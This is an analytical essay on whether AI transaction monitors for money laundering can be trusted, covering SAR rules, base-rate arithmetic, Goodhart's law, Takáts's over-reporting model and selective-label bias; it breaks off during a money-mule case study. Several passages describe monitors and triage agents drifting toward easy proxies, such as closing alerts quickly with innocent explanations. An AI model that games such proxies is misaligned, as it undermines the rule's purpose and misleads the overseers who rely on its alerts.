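# Can AI That Enforces Rules Be Trusted Under Adversarial Pressure? The Case of Money-Laundering Monitoring

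## How banks watch for money laundering and where AI enters

Money laundering is making criminal proceeds look like lawfully earned money. *AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), a payment simulator from AI Sweden and two Swedish banks, divides it into the usual three stages. Placement brings the proceeds into the financial system, for instance as a cash deposit. Layering moves them through a chain of accounts to make their origin hard to trace. In integration, the launderer spends or invests the money like anyone else. Banks have to take a broader view of the offence. As Jensen and Iosifidis point out in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2023), international standards treat practically any dealing with criminal proceeds as laundering, however simple the transaction and whatever the customer intended.

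Jensen and Iosifidis cite United Nations officials who put money laundering at 2.1 to 4% of the world economy. Östman and colleagues cite $3.1 trillion of illicit funds in 2023, and an estimate that efforts against laundering have a success rate as low as 0.2%. Because launderers hide their activity, these figures are guesses, and only their order of magnitude deserves much weight.

Governments rely on banks to detect money laundering because the money has to pass through them. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards, expects banks to know who their customers are, watch what they do and report anything suspicious. Banks watch customers mainly through transaction monitoring, the automated checking of payments for signs of laundering. The software ranges from a few fixed rules to machine-learning models, and AI agents have begun to take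 over part of the human review that follows.

### From a payment to a report

A small furniture importer in the United States might deposit $9,400 in cash, after making two similar deposits the week before and sending most of the money abroad the morning after each. US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000 in a day, suspicious or not, so people with something to hide often split their cash into smaller sums. This is called structuring, and it is an offence in itself.

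The bank records the deposit as an event, and overnight the monitoring system checks it against a set of criteria. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use to check compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), gives examples of such criteria, including a filter for cash between $7,000 and $10,000. The importer's deposit matches this filter, so the system raises an alert, which is a flag on a payment, an account or a group of events. If the bank's only cash filter had started at $10,000 a day, the deposit would not have raised an alert, a gap the manual warns about.

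A reviewer then triages the alert, deciding whether it deserves more work. Many legitimate events can trigger alerts, and the manual mentions an inheritance, a gift and the sale of a house. If the importer's file shows that it sells for cash at weekend markets, the reviewer may close the alert. Otherwise the alert becomes a case. An investigator goes through the account history, the customer file and outside sources such as news searches, and recommends whether to file a report. A designated person or committee then decides. FFIEC describes that decision as "an inherently subjective judgment" and asks examiners to look mainly at whether the bank has a sound process for making it.

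If the answer is yes, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury. The legal test stands in the federal regulation, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must report a transaction, completed or only attempted, that involves or adds up to at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that one of the following holds:

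- the money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction serves to disguise such money or to avoid a reporting requirement;
- the customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's rules;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for this customer, and the bank, having examined the facts, knows of no reasonable explanation.

The words "has reason to suspect" matter for automation because a bank can fall short if the facts it held gave grounds for suspicion, even if none of its employees suspected anything. The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place, which is the job of law enforcement.

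The bank has 30 calendar days to file a report from the day it first detects facts that may justify one, and up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. According to FFIEC, this period begins only once someone has carried out an appropriate review and found the activity suspicious, not when the alert is generated. The review should be done promptly. If laundering is still under way, the bank must also telephone the authorities immediately.

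The filter flagged the importer's deposits because of their amounts, but the legal test depends on their purpose. In October 2025, the US agencies stated in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that payments at or near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to file a SAR. The bank also needs some reason to suspect that the customer arranged them to avoid the cash report. A person or a system has to work out the purpose of the payments, and this is most of the work between an alert and a SAR.

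### What happens to the reports

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports 4.8 million SARs in the year to September 2025, the latest official count. That is about 13,000 a day, and up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. The total includes filings from casinos, money transmitters, brokers and others as well as banks. An accounting firm's summary of FinCEN data, Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), reports 4.1 million for calendar 2025, of which banks, savings associations and credit unions filed just under 2.2 million. The gap between the two totals seems too wide to be explained by the three-month difference in reporting periods, so they were probably counted differently.

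Filing is also very concentrated. According to FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), ten institutions, six of them banks, filed nearly half of the 2.75 million SARs in 2019, while more than half of all filers submitted fewer than ten each. If that pattern still holds, a change to the monitoring software at one very large bank can affect what the authorities see nationally.

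Once filed, a report goes into a database that 464 agencies can search. In fiscal 2025, those agencies and federal partners with their own direct links ran more than 63.9 million searches of Bank Secrecy Act data, which includes cash reports as well as SARs. The IRS also leads or takes part in review teams in 94 federal judicial districts. These teams read reports and assign the actionable ones to an agency as leads.

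FinCEN reports that 11.7% of the investigations opened by the tax authority's criminal investigation arm in fiscal 2025 originated in a Bank Secrecy Act filing. Nine in ten of those began with a SAR, so SARs started about one in ten of all new investigations. In 88.6% of new investigations, at least one such filing of some kind was linked to the main subject. The reports seem to serve more often as material for an investigation that began elsewhere than as the first tip.

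Jensen and Iosifidis note that banks generally receive little feedback on the reports they file. The bank also cannot tell the importer about the report, because the regulation forbids it to disclose a SAR or anything that would reveal that one exists.

### Rules, learned scores and agents

Three kinds of automation work along this path, and they raise different worries.

Fixed rules are the oldest monitoring method. Experts write them as if-then statements, such as "if an account takes in more than a set amount of cash within a set number of days, raise an alert." A rule-based system can apply many of these at once, with stricter versions for riskier groups of customers. Östman and colleagues, several of whom work in banks, write that most monitoring in practice is still rule-based. Rules are easy to explain to a supervisor, but anyone who learns or guesses the thresholds can easily work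 around them.

Learned scoring models replace the hand-written conditions with a pattern drawn from past data. In the notation of Jensen and Iosifidis, *x* is the recorded features of a payment, and the model estimates *F*(*x*), the probability that the bank should report a payment with those features. The system raises an alert when *F*(*x*) ≥ *ε*, where *ε* is a threshold the bank chooses. The same method can score a whole account or a customer, which often makes more sense because a single payment seldom shows much by itself.

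*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) uses features such as the number and total value of an account's payments over the past hour, day and week, the number of different parties it deals with, the balance of money in and money out, and how bursty its activity is. The model learns from labelled examples which combinations are suspicious, so no one has to decide that in advance. But a score alone doesn't explain why something was flagged, so Nahimana and Gaba want every alert to come with a reason in observable terms, such as a sixfold jump in an account's activity within an hour, followed by transfers to seven new parties in thirty minutes.

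Agents built on language models are used later in the process, for triage and investigation. A triage agent collects the customer file, payment history and outside sources, weighs them, and either closes the alert or passes it on. Some agents also draft the report. Unlike rules and scores, which select what a person will review, an agent can decide that no person needs to review an alert. It also goes beyond the amount of a payment to judge its purpose, which people used to do.

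### Why most alerts are wrong

Because laundering is rare among payments, even a fairly accurate detector can flag far more honest payments than laundering. If 100 of 100,000 payments are laundering, and a detector flags 90% of those and 2% of the honest payments, it will flag 90 laundering payments and 1,998 honest ones. Only about 4% of the flagged payments will be laundering.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
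|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

The detector raises 2,088 alerts and 90 of them are right, or 4.3%. The rest are false positives, alerts on activity that is not laundering. Two terms keep the two kinds of success apart. Recall is the share of laundering that the monitor flags, here 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are laundering, here 4.3%. If *p* is the share of payments that are laundering, *r* the recall and *f* the share of honest payments flagged, then

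precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is one in a thousand, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 4.8%. Halving *f* to 1% would nearly double precision, to 8.3%. For half the alerts to be right at 90% recall, the detector could flag only 90 of the 99,900 honest payments, or about 0.09%.

Overall accuracy does not show how well the detector catches money laundering. The detector classifies 98% of payments correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would be correct for 99.9% of them.

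Real systems seem to do no better than this made-up example. Nahimana and Gaba cite reports that more than 90 to 95% of the alerts from rule-based systems are false, and Jensen and Iosifidis put the figure at over 98%. Bank staff who review alerts therefore spend most of their time on innocent customers, which is one reason banks would like to automate the work.

It can also trade recall for precision. Nahimana and Gaba tested their models on synthetic payments with about the same rate of laundering as the example, setting the threshold for roughly 90% precision. On a test period of 1.43 million payments, their best single model raised 72 alerts, 64 of them correct. If the test period had the dataset's average laundering rate, it contained around 1,400 laundering payments, and the model missed about 95% of them.

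### What trust would mean here

Money-laundering monitoring is a good test of AI enforcement for reasons that apply beyond banking. The rule's purpose, which is to give the authorities useful intelligence and reduce laundering, can be stated separately from its wording. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), issued against Bank of America, describes what banks report as "essential financial intelligence" against laundering, terrorist financing, corruption and drug trafficking. A monitor cannot measure the value of intelligence directly, so it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the purpose, such as the number of alerts raised or reports filed. Proxies tend to stop tracking the purpose once people aim at them (Goodhart's law).

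Launderers also adapt to the rules. Structuring, which means splitting cash into smaller transactions, exists only because banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Practitioners told Östman and colleagues that detection is hard partly because criminals change strategy to avoid it and deliberately imitate normal customers. Spam filters and fraud models face adaptive opponents too, but someone usually complains when they fail. Laundering has no direct victim to alert the bank, so it can go unnoticed for longer than card fraud. Each bank also sees only its own part of the payment network.

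Whether we can trust an AI monitor under these conditions depends on three questions. The first is whether it catches the activity the rule targets, rather than activity that resembles past alerts or is easy to count. The FFIEC sensibly accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, but this means a bank can satisfy its examiners and still miss many such transactions.

The second question is whether the monitor keeps catching laundering as evaders adapt. A test on last year's payments measures how well it catches launderers who were trying to evade the monitor in use at the time.

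The third is whether anyone would notice if it stopped. Suppose recall in the worked example fell from 90% to 50% because launderers had found a way round the detector. The number of alerts would drop only from 2,088 to 2,048, which nobody would notice. Precision would fall from 4.3% to 2.4%. If reviewers recognised laundering, that might lower the SAR yield, the share of investigated alerts or cases that end in a SAR, but a lower yield could also mean that there was less laundering. Checking unflagged payments at random would not help much, since 1,000 of them would contain, on average, half of one laundering payment. And if a reviewer or an agent wrongly closed an alert, there might be little record of why, because a bank has no duty to document a decision not to file a SAR, as the agencies' FinCEN answers of October 2025 confirm.

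## Stating what the rule is for and what can be counted

Under US law, bank reports are meant to be useful to the people who read them. In *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, an association of large US banks, quotes the 1970 Bank Secrecy Act's aim of producing reports with a "high degree of usefulness" to law enforcement or national security officials. The wording in the law is now "highly useful", and FinCEN uses the same words for the information that banks' monitoring systems should help to generate. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) judges countries by outcomes, including whether the authorities use financial intelligence in their investigations, whether prosecutors convict launderers and whether criminals lose their proceeds.

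These are sensible statements of the rule's purpose, but a bank can't train a monitor on them. A learned model needs a label for each example, such as whether a payment was laundering or whether a report helped an investigation. The FATF's outcomes describe a country over several years, and they depend on police and courts as much as on banks. Usefulness applies to single reports, which is closer to what a model needs, but banks rarely find out which of their reports were useful.

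### No measure of laundering and little feedback

Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, find no credible estimate of how much money criminals launder, either worldwide or in single countries. Without one, a bank or a government cannot check whether the total is falling. They also find no credible estimates of most of the serious harms that the anti-laundering system exists to prevent. They conclude that governments have made minimal effort to evaluate how well any measure against laundering achieves its goals, although the system has global political support.

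Even a reliable total for laundered money would be hard to interpret. The economist Samuel Haak argues that changes in the volume of laundering are a confounded measure of how well criminals are doing, because the volume also depends on the value of dirty income. If criminals can easily spend cash without laundering it, they may launder less without being any worse off.

Feedback on individual reports would help more, but hardly anyone collects it. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, found that law enforcement agencies largely do not record how they use bank reports. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) reports that FinCEN therefore cannot give banks comprehensive feedback. In 2024 GAO was still asking for a consistent way to track the outcomes of US work against illicit finance.

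People judge a suspicious activity report (SAR) mostly by how it looks when the bank files it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective*, "quality" in practice means clear writing, a narrative that covers who, what, why and where, and correctly ticked boxes. A language model can learn to meet all these standards without making the report more useful to an investigator.

### How many reports anyone uses

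The available estimates run from 4% to over 90%, mainly because they count different things as use.

The Bank Policy Institute's study gives the lowest figure. It covered nineteen member banks with assets from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion. In 2017 they reviewed some 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs. Among the banks that kept records of inquiries from law enforcement, the median bank received a follow-up inquiry on 4% of its SARs. This probably understates how often law enforcement uses SARs, since investigators who find everything they need in FinCEN's database have no reason to contact the bank. The banks also have an interest in showing that much of their reporting is wasted.

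European authorities further investigated about 10% of the suspicious transaction reports they received, according to *From Suspicion to Action*, a 2017 report by Europol, the EU's police agency. That figure includes every report investigated further, whatever the outcome.

Auditors could check which cash reports agencies had opened. GAO counts roughly 167 million of these reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Agencies accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Some agencies also hold the data in their own systems, and the figure leaves out access through those. Agencies probably read SARs more often, since someone writes each SAR because of a suspicion, while banks file cash reports automatically.

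The high figures come from matching names. In fiscal 2025, IRS criminal investigators found a SAR associated with the main subject in nearly 80% of their investigations, and they searched Bank Secrecy Act data in 94% of cases (ABA Banking Journal, *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations*, 2026). But a search may find nothing of interest, and a SAR on a suspect may repeat what the investigator already knows.

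Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, prefers to count the investigations that a report started. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of IRS criminal investigations began this way, and the share has fallen four years in a row. Anthony estimates that this was only about 275 investigations, against 28.7 million reports of all kinds. The comparison is unfair to SARs, because most of those reports are routine cash reports and the IRS is only one of hundreds of agencies with access. The estimate of 275 is also rough. The IRS had not yet published its 2025 caseload, and 11.7% of the 2,631 investigations Anthony assumes would be 308.

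FinCEN also surveys the people who use its data. According to Anthony, 90% of law enforcement officials said they valued the data, and over 85% of respondents said the reports had helped in ways such as identifying new leads. FinCEN warns that response rates were below 80% and that it had not checked whether non-respondents differed from respondents. Users also get the information for free, so they have little reason to call it worthless.

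### The case for reports that nobody has read yet

Defenders of the system reply that a SAR may be useful years after the bank files it. An investigator looking into a fraud ring this year may find a five-year-old report on one member's account that names a business partner and a second bank. Lormel (2018), in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, called the reports essential to defending the country against terrorists and criminals. The IRS figures are consistent with the defenders' argument, since SARs are used in far more investigations than they start.

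Anthony answers that if reports help mainly after the authorities have noticed a crime, investigators could get the same records with a warrant. That seems only partly right, because an investigator first has to know which bank to ask, and a stored report can be used to identify the bank. But some uses are certainly minor. Anthony cites a former FinCEN director, William Fox, who asked the FBI what it did with the data and learned that the data was a good source for a suspect's verified name and address.

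The defenders' reply makes training a monitor even harder. If a SAR can become useful at any time, the bank can't label an unused one as a failure. By the time the label arrives, launderers may have changed their methods. Training on follow-up inquiries instead would lead the model to treat the 96% of SARs that receive none as worthless. It would also lead the model to flag more people whom the police were already investigating, since they are the most likely subjects of an inquiry.

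### What a bank can count instead

Banks therefore fall back on quantities they can count within days or weeks. Greg Baer, speaking for large banks before the US Senate Banking Committee in 2018, said their supervisors do the same. He complained that examiners, who do not know of a bank's successes with law enforcement, grade it on policies, procedures and numbers such as alerts generated and SARs filed.

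The number of alerts is the easiest count to raise, and it doesn't show whether any alert was right. If the detector in the previous section's worked example flagged 4% of honest payments instead of 2% but caught no more laundering, the number of alerts would almost double, from 2,088 to 4,086. A bank has reason to raise the count if it wants to look vigilant, and to cap it if it is short of reviewers.

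Counting SARs at least reflects someone's judgement that the activity was suspicious, but it also rewards filing on weak suspicions and splitting one scheme into several reports. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a lawyer's account of past filings, describes reports that left out critical information and some that the activity did not warrant. The count also depends on the wording of the rule. According to a FinCEN analysis cited by GAO, banks would have filed 21% fewer SARs in 2018 if the government had doubled the dollar thresholds for reporting, even with no change in what criminals did.

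SAR yield looks like a better measure because simply raising more alerts no longer improves the result. If each SAR came from a single alert, the yield at the nineteen banks was about 4%. A model that maximises yield will concentrate on patterns that reviewers already recognise and can easily write up. Structuring is probably one of these, since it accounted for 18% of alerts at the banks that recorded alerts by type. A new typology will have a poor yield at first because reviewers don't yet know what to look for, so the model will learn not to flag it. Reviewers can also raise the yield by filing SARs on alerts they would once have closed.

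The term "false-positive rate" has two meanings. Statisticians mean the share of honest payments that the detector flags, which was 2% in the worked example. Bank staff usually mean the share of alerts that prove wrong, which was about 96% in the same example. Raising the threshold normally reduces both, but the monitor then misses more laundering. A monitor that never raises an alert has no false positives. Banks have to estimate the rate from their reviewers' decisions. If a reviewer wrongly closes an alert on real laundering, the bank counts it as a false positive, and the next version of the model may learn to ignore such payments.

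Closing time, the time from an alert to a decision, matters because the law sets deadlines and because laundering can continue while the alert waits. But filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) takes much longer than closing an alert without one. In a survey described in Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, banks spent an average of 21.41 hours on each SAR, against FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. A reviewer or triage agent under pressure to be quick will therefore do best by finding an innocent explanation and closing the alert. This most affects alerts about networks of companies in several countries, which take longest to understand.

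Cost per alert has a similar effect, since the cheapest investigation is one that skips outside sources. It can also fall when total spending rises. The nineteen banks spent about $2.4 billion on compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act and related rules, or $150 for each of their 16 million alerts. If they added another 16 million trivial alerts and had software close them at $1 each, the average would drop to about $75 while total spending rose by $16 million. Neither average includes the harm to customers who lose accounts because of mistaken suspicions, or the harm to society from laundering that the banks missed.

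Tracking all six together still misses laundering that the monitor never flagged, because each one covers only what happened to existing alerts or reports.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when someone starts to use it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens. In the paper, *G* is the true goal and *M* is the metric that stands in for it. The person in charge can't see *G*, so they select whatever has a high *M*, such as every account scoring above a threshold *c*.

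In the regressional variant, the metric is the goal plus random noise, *M* = *G* + noise. Selecting high values of *M* picks out accounts that are truly suspicious and accounts with a lot of noise. Suppose true suspiciousness and noise are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. An account that scores 6 then has an expected true value of only 3. The other 3 points might come from a car dealer's unusually good week. Only a perfect metric avoids this, but a bank that knows about it can discount its highest scores.

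The extremal variant occurs when a metric is used to select cases unlike those it was checked on. A bank may have found that accounts paying 30 different people in a week are more suspicious than accounts paying three. If it then looks for the accounts with the most payees, it will find payroll companies and charities that pay thousands. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as extremal whether the bank's model was too simple or the relationship between payees and suspicion is really different at that scale.

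A causal failure requires someone to change the metric, not just select by it. A bank might notice that branches which file more SARs also receive more inquiries from the police. Both happen because those branches have more criminals among their customers. If head office gives every branch a quota of SARs, quiet branches will file more reports without having more criminal customers, and the correlation between reports and inquiries will weaken.

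In the adversarial variant, the link between the measure and the goal breaks because other people have different goals. A launderer who learns that the bank scores sudden bursts of payments will spread them out, so a low score no longer indicates an innocent account. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect when the party exploiting the measure is the one the regulator is trying to motivate. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A bank does much the same when it files thousands of pointless SARs because its supervisor counts them.

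In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur, and that long tails favour the strong form. This is a worry for monitoring because some honest payments are very odd, like those of the payroll companies, and a model that searches for extremes will find them.

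All four variants can contribute to proxy drift, in which a monitor gradually comes to improve a proxy at the expense of the rule's purpose. Only the adversarial variant needs an opponent, so a bank's monitor could drift even if launderers never changed their behaviour.

### When fines produce too many reports

Takáts (2006) models a bank's incentives to report in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, which he describes as the first formal analysis of money-laundering enforcement. A bank that fears a fine for failing to report a suspicious transaction can protect itself by reporting more. If it reports every transaction, the authorities learn no more than if it had reported none.

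The model has one payment, one bank and a government. The payment is laundering with probability *α*. If the bank pays a monitoring cost *m*, it sees a signal that is either high or low and is correct with probability *δ*. The bank can then file a report at cost *c*. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank *F*. The bank is not fined for reporting an innocent payment.

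Suppose 100 of 1,000 payments are laundering (*α* = 0.1) and a signal is right 90% of the time (*δ* = 0.9). These numbers are invented, and the laundering rate is unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic readable. The signal is high for 90 laundering payments and 90 honest ones, and low for 10 laundering payments and 810 honest ones. A payment with a high signal therefore has a 50% chance of being laundering, and one with a low signal has about a 1.2% chance.

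In the model, the government's best effort on a payment is proportional to the probability it assigns to laundering. Suppose its chance of uncovering the truth equals that probability. If the bank reports only payments with high signals, the government uncovers half of the 90 reported laundering payments and almost none of the 10 unreported ones, so it prosecutes about 45. If the bank reports all 1,000 payments, or none, the government sees a 10% chance of laundering in each and prosecutes only 10.

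The size of the fine determines which of these happens. If monitoring costs $20 a payment and each report costs $100, monitoring all 1,000 payments and reporting the 180 high signals costs the bank $38,000. Those reports cover 90 laundering payments, each with a 1.2% chance of discovery if unreported, and so avoid about 1.1 expected fines. The bank will therefore monitor only if the fine is at least about $35,000. Reporting the other 820 payments would cost another $82,000 and avoid only about 0.12 expected fines, so it is worthwhile only if the fine exceeds about $672,000.

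| Fine for a missed report | What the bank does | Chance that a reported payment is laundering | Laundering payments prosecuted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does not monitor or report | No reports | 10 |
| About $35,000 to $672,000 | Reports high signals only | 50% | 45 |
| Above $672,000 | Reports everything | 10% | 10 |

As the fine increases, prosecutions rise and then fall back to where they started, a pattern Takáts calls the information Laffer curve. Fines should also go down when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder. That already makes a missed report riskier for the bank, and a higher fine may push it into reporting everything.

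The most questionable assumption behind this result is that a report carries no information beyond its existence. A real SAR has a narrative, amounts and names, so an agency can rank reports or search them. A million extra reports on other people do little harm to an investigator looking up a known suspect, but they do more harm to review teams that read reports in search of new leads. Takáts also assumes that the bank is honest, that it can never be certain about a payment, and that nobody can later reconstruct what it knew when it decided. The last assumption may fit AI monitors less well than human staff if banks keep the monitors' scores and the data behind them.

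Takáts's US data are consistent with the model. FinCEN's fines for neglected reporting rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. SARs from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly level. In 2005 FinCEN warned that banks seemed to be filing to avoid scrutiny, whether or not they found the activity suspicious. But the data cover one country over less than a decade, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, such as new priorities after the attacks of September 2001. The number of reports has kept growing. All filers together submitted fewer than 700,000 SARs in 2004. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) gives a total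 of 4.7 million for fiscal 2024.

Better data from Italy suggest the opposite. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses records of on-site inspections and of the number and quality of each bank's reports to compare how reporting changed at inspected banks and at others. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Inspection is a different kind of pressure from a large fine, and Italian banks may have been on the rising part of the curve. Still, the study shows that more reports under pressure need not mean worse ones.

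Takáts proposes lower fines, periods in which banks with good reporting face no fines, and a fee for each report, which the government could pay back to the industry as a whole. The fee would give banks a reason not to file on weak suspicions. He also expected technology to make reports cheaper, and AI that drafts them does. In the example, if the cost of a report falls from $100 to $10, the bank reports everything once the fine reaches $67,000, rather than $672,000. If a report cost less than about $2.80 and monitoring still cost $20 a payment, any fine high enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything.

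## Choosing the examples the model learns from

A bank rarely learns which of its reports were useful, so it has to train its model on other labels. It can use the SARs it has filed, its investigators' decisions on alerts, crimes that the police or courts have confirmed, or simulated laundering. The model will learn to predict whichever of these the bank chooses.

### Four sources of labels

Banks usually use past SARs as training examples because they already have them. These reports record the bank's suspicions, which vary widely in strength. Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026), in *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, trained models on 148 insurance claims that Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer, had refused to pay and had reported as suspected laundering. They found no laundering prosecutions for these cases in public court records. One claim was for a sports car worth about $80,000 whose electronic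 identity matched a car reported stolen. Another was for a damaged television worth about $2,000, and the customer could not show that his company had properly transferred it to him. Both are labelled as positive examples, and the label does not reflect how much stronger the evidence was for the car.

Investigators' decisions add examples of innocent alerts. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a Norwegian bank's dataset with 750 reported transactions, 1,260 that investigators dismissed after a thorough inquiry, 14,932 dismissed after a brief one, and 16,192 that the bank had never flagged. The model's developers treated all but the 750 reported transactions as honest. Brief dismissals outnumbered thorough ones by about twelve to one, so most of the evidence of innocence was weak. Innocent activity can also be labelled suspicious. Östman and colleagues note that reviewers who see mostly false alarms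 may report some payments as a precaution, and that accounts can attract suspicion merely for dealing with a suspect.

Confirmed crimes are the strongest evidence, but they are few. According to Östman and colleagues, banks usually hear of a conviction late, if at all. Convictions also over-represent the kinds of laundering that prosecutors can prove.

| Label | Cost to the bank | Typical delay | Main bias |
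|---|---|---|---|
| Past SARs | Low, as the bank has already filed them | Weeks or months | Towards what the bank already suspects |
| Investigators' decisions | Staff time for every alert | Days to months | Covers only flagged activity, and hasty dismissals count as honest |
| Confirmed crimes | Low, as the police and courts do the work | Months or years | Towards crimes that the authorities pursue and can prove |
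| Simulated laundering | Building and tuning the simulator | None | Towards patterns that the designers thought of |

### Labels exist only where someone looked

SARs, investigators' decisions and, to a lesser extent, confirmed crimes suffer from the selective-labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Similarly, a bank learns whether a payment was suspicious only if someone investigates it.

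*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the recorded label as *Y* = *ZY*\*, where *Y*\* is the true outcome and *Z* is 1 if someone observed that outcome and 0 if not. A laundering payment that nobody investigated therefore gets the label 0, the same as an honest payment.

Suppose a bank's customers laundered money in two ways last year, with 100 cases of each. Pattern A is repeated cash deposits just below $10,000, and pattern B is payments for overpriced imports. The bank's old rules mainly targeted cash, so investigators found 80 cases of A and only 5 of B. The other 115 cases are labeled as honest activity in the training data.

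| | True cases | Cases with a laundering label | Caught by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Pattern B | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 85 | 100 |

A new model that catches every case of A and none of B finds 80 of the 85 labelled cases, so its recall on the labels is 94%. Its true recall is 100 of 200, or 50%. The 20 cases of A that the old rules missed wrongly count as false positives.

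Training on these labels is likely to produce such a model. If no honest payments resembled either pattern, a model that fitted the labels perfectly would score A at 80% and B at 5%. Any threshold between those scores would exclude B.

The bank now replaces its old rules with this model. Investigators see only what the model flags, so they confirm 100 cases of A and none of B. The positive examples for the next round of training therefore include no cases of B. If the next model again catches only A, its recall measured on these labels will be 100%, but its true recall will still be 50%.

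*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) proves that a similar loop arises when police use a model to decide where to patrol. Officers discover crime where the model sends them, and the model, retrained on those discoveries, sends them back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but cannot remove it entirely. Banks get fewer such reports because laundering has no direct victim.

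Jensen and Iosifidis give two conditions under which a model trained only on flagged clients can be used to score everyone. First, among clients with the same recorded features, those the old system flagged must be no more likely to deserve a report than those it did not. Second, every type of client who might deserve a report must have had some chance of being flagged.

Both conditions are hard to meet at once. If the old system applied fixed rules to the same recorded features, clients with identical features were treated the same, so the first condition holds. But clients below the thresholds had no chance of being flagged, so the second condition fails. Tips from branch staff would give more clients a chance of being flagged, but staff act on things the data leaves out, such as a customer's nervousness, which breaks the first condition. *Learning under selective labels in the presence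 of expert consistency* (2018) calls the second condition rarely reasonable, because cases that people consistently let through never enter the labelled data. A bank could meet the second condition by investigating some unflagged activity at random.

Another option is to train the model on related offences as well. Goldar and colleagues added to the training data 1,582 claims that Fremtind had concluded were fraud and 1,800 in which it suspected fraud but lacked evidence. When investigators could review only the top few per cent of claims, a model trained on laundering alone caught 53% of the reported laundering, compared with 4% for claims picked at random. Treating all three groups as a single "suspicious" class raised the share caught to 65%, while training the model to distinguish them gave 58%.

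Having more examples probably helped. But every laundering claim in the data had first gone through a fraud investigation, so a model could also do well by learning which claims investigators tend to examine. Fremtind settles 99.9% of claims without investigation and treats them as legitimate. The experiment therefore can't show whether the wider labels help find kinds of laundering that investigators don't suspect.

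### A live test on money mules

A money mule is someone whose account receives criminal money, often from fraud, and passes it on. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding mules at OCBC, the Singapore bank that employs the authors. Mules are easier to find than most launderers because fraud has victims who can go to the police.

The positive labels came from police orders to seize funds and from mules the bank's analysts had confirmed. The negatives were customers the analysts had cleared. This gave 2,176 records, 77% of them mules. Since mules are much rarer among customers overall, the team added negatives from the unlabelled population until there were five for every mule. If they did this for all 1,680 mules, about 94% of the negatives were customers nobody had checked.

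The model is a set of decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. It uses 280 features, such as the ratio of money in to money out over the past 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, the number of accounts a customer holds, and how recently they opened one. A second step calculates how much each feature raised or lowered a customer's score. A language model then turns the ten largest contributions into a short explanation for the analyst.

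Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four weeks in December 2025. For each test week, they trained it on data from January 2025 until eight weeks before that week, and validated it on the eight weeks in between. The model scored 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts could investigate about 100. A score of 0.8 or more raised an alert.

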